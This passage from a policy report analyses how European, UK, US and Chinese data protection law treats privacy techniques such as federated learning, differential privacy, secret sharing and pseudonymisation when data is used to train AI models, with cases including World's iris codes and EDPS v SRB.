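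Privacy techniques matter most in the second and third steps. The board writes that technical safeguards can help a developer pass the necessity test even if they fall short of anonymity. It also asks whether a less intrusive method would serve the purpose just as effectively, so the existence of a technique can count against companies that don't use it. If one company can train a good keyboard model without uploading what people type, another will find it harder to argue that it needs the uploads. Companies face less pressure to use differential privacy because it often reduces accuracy. A chatbot company could cite VaultGemma's test scores to argue that private training is not yet as effective.

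In the third step, the board accepts that extra measures can tip the balance towards the developer, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Data minimisation is a legal obligation, so if federated learning is the least intrusive workable method, using it may simply be compliance. The board's examples of extra measures include letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts, leaving time between collecting and using data so that people can object, and replacing real names with invented ones.

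The board also asks whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and warns that a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that they could. It cites a case about Meta in which the EU Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify processing on such a large scale when users could not reasonably expect it. A keyboard maker that relied on legitimate interests would therefore have to explain why people would expect their private messages to train a model, however well it protected the updates.

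Purpose limitation applies throughout. The board wants developers to specify the type of model, its expected functions and what they already know about how they will use it. Google's access policies for Recorder set the amount of noise but let the analyst ask any question, so they could not meet this requirement alone.

Google's 2025 paper for governments asked for more definite rewards for using privacy-enhancing techniques. The GDPR already partly provides two of these rewards. Regulators must consider a company's technical safeguards when they set fines, and a company that can't identify the people in its data doesn't have to answer some of their requests. The GDPR does not presume that a company may keep data longer because it uses these techniques.

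### Federated learning still needs a legal basis

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) jointly published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* on 10 June 2025. According to the AEPD's announcement, *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), federated learning can make AI models more protective of personal data.

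The paper itself is more cautious. It identifies three places where federated learning may involve personal data: the phone or hospital that trains on its own records, the updates, and the finished model. Even when records stay on a phone, data protection law still requires the provider to have a legal basis for the training, explain it clearly to users and secure it properly. The two authorities warn against assuming that updates or models are anonymous, though they consider both updates and local training less risky than sharing whole datasets.

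They credit federated learning with helping data minimisation because the other parties receive model parameters instead of records. A footnote adds that it "does not influence the amount of training data to be used locally". Defenders and critics of the technique disagree over whether minimisation means limiting exposure or limiting use. Gboard's training exposes far less data than a central archive would, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data used.

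The authorities also write that federated learning could make organisations with large amounts of data less reluctant to share what they know, which would help collaborative projects such as common data spaces. They list this as a security benefit. Within a few pages, they compare federated learning with centralised training and then welcome projects that might not otherwise happen.

British advice is similar. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a government blog post written from a regulator's perspective, advises developers to combine federated learning with other techniques if their risk assessment shows that model updates could expose people. This helps them meet the duty to build data protection into a system's design. The UK regulator's own 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies recommends them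 to organisations that share large amounts of sensitive data, but states that the processing must still be lawful, fair and transparent.

### Iris codes split between several parties

In a case before Bavaria's data protection authority, the developer of World, formerly Worldcoin, claimed that its data was anonymous. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb and turns each image into a string of digits, the iris code. It compares each new code with those on record so that nobody can sign up twice. The Bavarian authority led the European investigation because the company behind the project had its EU base in Bavaria.

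In 2024 World stopped keeping whole iris codes and began splitting each one between several parties. In a simple version of this method, the system hides the digit 7 by picking two random digits, say 4 and 8, and then a third, 5, that brings the total to a number ending in 7. Each party gets one of the three digits. Two parties who combine their digits still learn nothing about the hidden one, because the third could be anything. Each party can do part of the arithmetic on the digits it holds, so together they can measure how closely a new code matches the old ones without reassembling any of them. World argued that data split in this way are anonymous, which would mean people have no right under the GDPR to have them deleted.

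On 19 December 2024 the authority ordered World to set up a deletion procedure that complies with the GDPR, get explicit consent for some of its processing, and delete certain records it had collected without an adequate legal basis. World replied that the findings largely concerned practices it had already replaced. It appealed, asking a court whether its technique met the EU's definition of anonymisation.

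Older European guidance, which the EDPB still applies, considers data anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer things about them. World's system exists to recognise people who come back, so it links visits by the same person. World's best argument is that no party can read an iris code or connect its share with a person, but the system still links those visits.

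Splitting iris codes among several organisations is much safer than keeping them in one database, because a thief would have to break into several organisations and nobody can replace a stolen iris. World was already scanning eyes before it introduced this method, so the technique did not give it access to the data. If the argument that the data was anonymous had succeeded, the company would no longer have had to delete people's data on request.

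### The same data, personal for one company and not for another

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymisation, a simpler way of hiding identities. The case, EDPS v SRB, arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte (SCL, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*).

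The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) decided that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice of the European Union set the annulment aside in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025). According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court ruled that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person, that coded data are not always personal data for whoever receives them, and that the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data.

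The second point helps developers. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, whether data is personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same file can therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. If a hospital sent coded records to an AI developer that had no realistic way of identifying the patients, the developer could argue that the GDPR, including its limits on purpose, doesn't apply to its copy. If that argument succeeded, only the contract with the hospital would restrict how the developer used the records.

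The third point works against this. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court judges the duty to name recipients from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects the data. So the hospital would have to tell patients about the developer even if the developer could not identify any of them. Telling patients would prevent the kind of surprise felt by people affected by the Mastercard deal, but it would not give them a say.

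Coded data may also remain personal for a recipient who could plausibly learn details that identify someone, such as the birthdays in medConfidential's example of the mother of three.

The ruling is less useful to a company that collects data for itself. Google decides what Recorder's enclave analyses and which phones upload, so it can't present itself as an outside recipient like Deloitte. It could argue that it never holds data it can read, but cheap attacks on enclaves make it harder to show that reading the data isn't reasonably likely.

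### The proposal to narrow the meaning of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because someone else could use them to identify a person. Murphy and Shrishak explain that the Commission would also have gained the power to specify when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations. They fear companies would then adopt these techniques to avoid having to consider people's rights. They add that a definition tied to identifying individuals leaves out harms to groups, such as the insurer's higher premiums for a whole line of work.

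Their concern about incentives is justified, because under a fixed technical standard a developer could code its data to meet the standard and then train on them for any purpose. Supporters can answer that the present uncertainty discourages companies from investing in protection, since a company that codes its data carefully may face the same duties as one that does nothing. A clear standard might lead more companies to protect their data, but their reward would be that the law no longer covered those data.

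The data protection authorities opposed the change. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). More than 130 civil society organisations and unions called the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

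The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they would add wording on coded data and on when a person counts as identifiable, which could bring back part of the Commission's idea. They would also let developers use some sensitive data to build and run AI systems, with added safeguards.

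Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the definition as only superficially unchanged. Under the member states' position, companies with a legitimate interest could train on personal data without coding it first, and people would keep the right to object. The EDPB would advise on how to apply coding and anonymisation consistently. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

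The package would also define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time. Under its purpose limitation rule, the GDPR already treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected data, provided that the organisation applies safeguards. A broad definition would let more model training qualify as research, with or without privacy techniques.

All of this was still a proposal in early December 2026. Rudl reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February, after which negotiations with the member states could begin. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed the more than 1,000 amendments that members had already tabled on data protection and online privacy. For now the GDPR's definition remains in force, and EDPS v SRB guides how courts read it.

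The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law with a confusingly similar name, amends the EU's AI Act, not the GDPR. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that create fake nude images. It did not change what counts as personal data.

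### Consent for reading a device

In Europe, collecting even perfectly anonymous data can require consent. Separate online privacy rules require a company to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. The EU Court of Justice held in 2019 that this applies whether or not the information is personal, so adding noise to a phone's report or encrypting it doesn't remove the need for consent.

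The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus would add exceptions to the cookie rules for measuring audiences and keeping devices secure. These exceptions depend on why a company wants the information, and a company that uses no privacy technique could also rely on them. Murphy and Shrishak warn that relaxing the rules could help dominant advertising companies such as Google.

In 2025 the UK regulator began considering whether to let publishers show some low-risk forms of advertising without asking for consent, as part of a plan to encourage advertising models that protect privacy better. This change would make privacy techniques more attractive than they were under the Privacy Sandbox, when advertisers could keep using cookies. People who accept every cookie banner would be tracked less, but people who refuse them all could be shown a form of advertising they can now decline.

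### Promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the FTC mostly checks whether companies keep their privacy promises. In early 2024, its staff warned companies that claims about privacy-enhancing technologies must be true, including claims that a product provides encryption or anonymity. The FTC had already accused the video-call company Zoom in 2020 of promising end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could give it access to customers' meetings.

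Its staff have also rejected the claim that hashing makes data anonymous. Hashing turns an email address into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. But two companies that hash the same address get the same string, so they can still match their customers. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' data with Facebook and others for advertising, including hashed email addresses that Facebook could match with its users. The secret numbers in private set intersection stop a recipient from making such matches alone.

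In November 2024, FTC staff warned that data clean rooms, cloud services in which companies combine their data under agreed restrictions, don't automatically protect privacy. A clean room can limit which queries each company runs and what results come out, but the companies choose the limits and can make them very loose. Clean rooms can also make it easier for companies to share data they would otherwise have kept separate. Yew and colleagues make the same point about combining separate datasets.

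This approach works against companies that exaggerate their privacy protection, but does little about those that describe it accurately. A company that discloses a weak epsilon accurately, or combines two datasets exactly as it said it would, has not deceived anyone. The FTC would have to argue that the practice was unfair, the harder route that Whitney and Norman described for face recognition. American enforcement of purpose limitation depends mainly on a company's own promises, so a company can avoid much of it by promising less.

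### A policy designed to increase data use

China's government openly promotes privacy techniques as a way to get more value out of data. In December 2022 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a policy on building markets for data, often known as the Twenty Data Measures. It treats data as a factor of production, like land, labour and capital. Government bodies and public institutions hold large amounts of data that others can't use. The policy encourages them to offer these data to society as models, verification services and similar products, provided that the raw data stay where they are and the data are "usable but not visible".

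Federated learning, enclaves and computation on encrypted data all fit that formula. A bank could check an applicant's details against public records without receiving the records, or a company could buy access to a model trained on them. This protects people better than selling copies of the files would, but the policy's aim is to widen the use of data that are not yet widely used. The purpose limitation rule in China's Personal Information Protection Law still applies to personal information, but the law, like the GDPR, excludes anonymised information. How far the policy expands the use of personal data therefore depends partly on how readily Chinese regulators accept that data nobody can see are anonymous.
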